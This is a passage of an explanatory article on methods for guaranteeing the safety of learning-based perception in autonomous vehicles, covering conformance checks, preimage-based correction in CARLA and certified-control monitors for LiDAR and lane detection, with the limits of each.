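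The method doesn't calculate a new limit for the new city, though in this small example that would be easy to do from the same images. An interval based on 30 errors runs from 10.4% to 20.7%, which gives a limit of 4.3% with the usual 95% confidence. That may be more useful for deciding whether to operate there than 47% confidence in the old limit.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated agent that moves towards a target in a 12-by-12-unit square. The agent knows its own position but receives noisy estimates of the target's. The model checker proved a success rate of at least 58%, while the actual rate was 100%. In the original environment, four new data sets gave conformance confidences between 65% and 78%. The researchers then added a constant offset to the estimates in ten altered environments, where the success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5% and the conformance confidence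 was zero.

The separation is perfect, but the altered environments were extreme. The smallest offset was 2.45 units, and the agent has to come within 2 units of the target. The researchers excluded smaller offsets because they could not tell whether the model still covered them, but an operator would most need an answer in those cases. Anyone who required 90% confidence would also have rejected the original environment.

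Another weakness is that the researchers calculate a confidence for each state but report only the median. They do this because the lowest value is often based on very few samples, but the proof needs the probabilities in every state to lie inside their intervals. With a median of 70%, the confidence could still be zero in nearly half of the states, and the agent may have to pass through those.

Wider intervals fit more environments but weaken the safety limit, because they allow worse behaviour. An interval from 0 to 100% would fit every city but prove almost nothing. The guarantee also depends on the size of the model's grid cells. In a separate comparison, halving the cell width from 1 unit to 0.5 raised the proved success rate for the same agent from 3.6% to 99.98%.

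The second test used images of Mountain Car with random noise added to the pixels. The researchers proved a success rate of 99.91% from two example states. In one of these, the car is 0.25 units from the goal and moving towards it at its top speed of 0.07 units per step, so the hard part is over and it needs only about four more steps. They also measured conformance only on images with the same level of noise as before, so the tests in altered environments involved no images.

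The method narrows the gap between sampled and new conditions, and it could do so with a real camera as well as a simulated one. It requires labelled images from the new place before the vehicle operates there, and it assumes conditions don't change after those images are taken. Like the earlier Markov models, it also assumes that errors in successive frames are independent once the state is known.

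### Working back from the estimate

A moving vehicle would need to know its true state to check a perception contract, and neither a better camera model nor data from a new city provides that.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* therefore uses the contract in reverse. If M(x) is the set of estimates the contract allows in state x, then

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y is in M(x)}

is the set of states that could have produced the estimate y. Mathematicians call this the preimage of y.

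The toy car's contract is |v| ≤ 0.1 + 0.5|x|, which applies to offsets up to 1 m. If the network outputs an offset of 0.4 m and the contract holds, the true offset can be anywhere from 0.2 m to 1 m on the same side of the centre. The contract allows an error of 0.2 m at the lower end of that range and 0.6 m at the upper end.

If the toy car acted on the riskiest state in this set, it would behave as if it were 1 m from the centre and move back by 0.5 m instead of 0.2 m. If it was actually 0.2 m from the centre, it would end up 0.3 m away on the other side, which is farther out than before but still safe.

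The researchers tested the correction in CARLA, with a car that keeps its lane and its distance from the vehicle in front. One network finds that vehicle, and LaneNet finds the lane. The exact preimage of a contract is difficult to calculate, so they trained a Bayesian neural network to approximate it. The network's weights are random, so running it several times on one estimate gives a spread of possible states. They trained and validated the network on about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates from three hours of driving in 20 kinds of weather.

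The study combined three roads, six weather settings and three controllers into 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception. With the two networks, it was safe in the nine clear-sky scenarios but unsafe in all 45 with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe.

| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Made safe by the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit | 15 | 6 |
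| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 15 |

In the 33 recovered scenarios, the corrected car took an average of only 2.8% longer than a car with perfect perception.

The researchers attribute the 12 remaining failures to moments when the true state lay outside the calculated set. On test data, the set contained the true state in 91.2% of cases. But the researchers examined logs only from the failed runs. If the successful runs contained similar misses, the misses alone can't explain why the other runs failed. The controller also mattered, since the correction worked in every scenario with one controller and in fewer than half with another. Controllers take the car to different positions and may also differ in how much error they tolerate.

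The theorem behind the method assumes that any command that keeps the riskiest state safe also keeps every less risky state safe. This makes sense for the distance to the vehicle in front, because braking that is hard enough for a 10 m gap is also hard enough for a 20 m gap. It fails for lane keeping if the set of possible positions includes both sides of the centre. A car near the left edge has to steer right, and the same command could take a car near the right edge out of the lane. The theorem therefore doesn't cover cases in which the network's estimate is so uncertain that the car could be on either side.

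The correction narrows the gap left by the unknown state, but it assumes that the set always contains the true state. That assumption again depends on the conditions in the training data. With a real camera or a new kind of weather, the set could fail to contain the true state without any visible sign.

### Evidence that a small program can check

A separate program could check the car's perception while it drives. Jackson and colleagues want such a monitor to be simple enough to verify, to intervene only when necessary, and to prevent accidents in a wide range of normal conditions. They argue that a monitor with its own perception system can't meet all three requirements.

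Snow makes it hard to set a threshold for a simple LiDAR monitor, because some beams hit snowflakes. The monitor might stop the car if more than 10% of the beams return from nearby, but it would then miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer than 10% of them. With a lower threshold, it would stop the car in snow on an empty road. A program that can distinguish snowflakes from obstacles would solve the problem, but it would probably be too complicated to verify.

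In certified control, the main driving system does the difficult work and supplies evidence that its next action is safe, so the monitor only has to check this evidence. Jackson and colleagues call the evidence a certificate. The driving system produces a new one for every action, whereas an analyst usually checks the other certificates described here before the vehicle is used.

For snow, the certificate contains LiDAR points selected by the driving system, which leaves out those it classifies as snowflakes. The monitor checks that every point is at least the car's stopping distance away, that the points extend across the whole lane, and that there are no large gaps between them. Each point shows that a beam reached it without hitting anything on the way. If neighbouring points in a row are at most 10 cm apart and the rows are at most 20 cm apart, an obstacle wider than 10 cm and taller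 than 20 cm must block at least one beam, and the monitor would then detect a point that is too close.

The driving system can't hide a large obstacle by classifying it as snow, because removing the obstacle's points would leave a gap and the monitor would reject the certificate. To prevent the driving system from inventing points, the sensor would add a digital signature to each one. The researchers found that signing and checking 100 points can take as little as 1.4 milliseconds, but they did not include signatures in their experiments.

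They proved by hand that the monitor's code follows its specification. They also proved the geometric argument and used a logic solver to check the argument for up to 99 points. The monitor has 32 lines of code, while the driving system's snow filter has 2,162. All but 98 of the filter's lines are in two general-purpose libraries, which a conventional proof would also have to cover.

The researchers tested the system on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow. The monitor accepted the certificate when the road behind the confetti was clear. They then altered the driving system so that it wrongly filtered out thin plastic cables, which represented fallen branches. The monitor rejected the certificate and prevented the car from driving on.

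This test used a physical sensor, and the proof needs no surrogate, error statistics or estimate of the car's true position. That is a major advantage over the other remedies. The proof still depends on the sensor measuring correctly and the brakes working. It also covers only obstacles that exceed both size limits, so a tall but very thin pole could go undetected. The monitor checks only shape and size, so it cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same shape and size.

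### Why lane markings are harder

Jackson and colleagues also designed a certificate for camera-based lane detection and a version that uses LiDAR to check that the lane lines lie on the ground. They had not verified either monitor when they published the design.

In the camera version, the driving system gives the monitor the image, a curve for each lane line, and the transformation between the image and a view from above. The monitor first checks that the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, which is 12 feet (3.7 m) on a US freeway. It then checks the lines against the image. It picks out edges and bright areas, draws the proposed lines in the camera's view, and measures how well the two match, giving more weight to areas close to the car.

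Cameras provide weaker evidence than LiDAR here. A laser beam that travels 30 m without hitting anything is physical proof that its path is clear. A bright stripe in an image might be a lane line or an old marking left over from roadworks. Two old markings could be parallel, 12 feet apart and clearly visible, and so pass both tests. The monitor can therefore confirm that the proposed lines are in the image, but not that they mark the lane.

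The driving system also chooses the brightness thresholds and supplies the transformation, and a signature on the image doesn't protect either. If the transformation is wrong, lines with the wrong spacing can appear 12 feet apart in the view from above. The monitor would need its own check of the camera's position and angle, which change with the car's load and the slope of the road.

Snow, glare or worn paint can cause the opposite problem. If the markings are barely visible, the driving system may still find the lane from other clues, such as the road's edge or the car ahead, but it can't produce the evidence the monitor expects. The same happens when another vehicle briefly hides a line, because the monitor judges each frame separately. The researchers suggest combining evidence from several frames.

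Certified control does not need a camera surrogate or a known true state, but for lane keeping it adds the assumption that visible, correctly spaced lines mark the right lane. The consistency check on runway corners has a similar limitation with parallel runways. When a monitor rejects the evidence it is given, the vehicle needs a safe alternative. An aircraft on approach can usually go around, but Jackson and colleagues consider emergency braking on an empty highway clearly unacceptable. They also consider handing control to a human driver problematic, because people become less vigilant when they only supervise.
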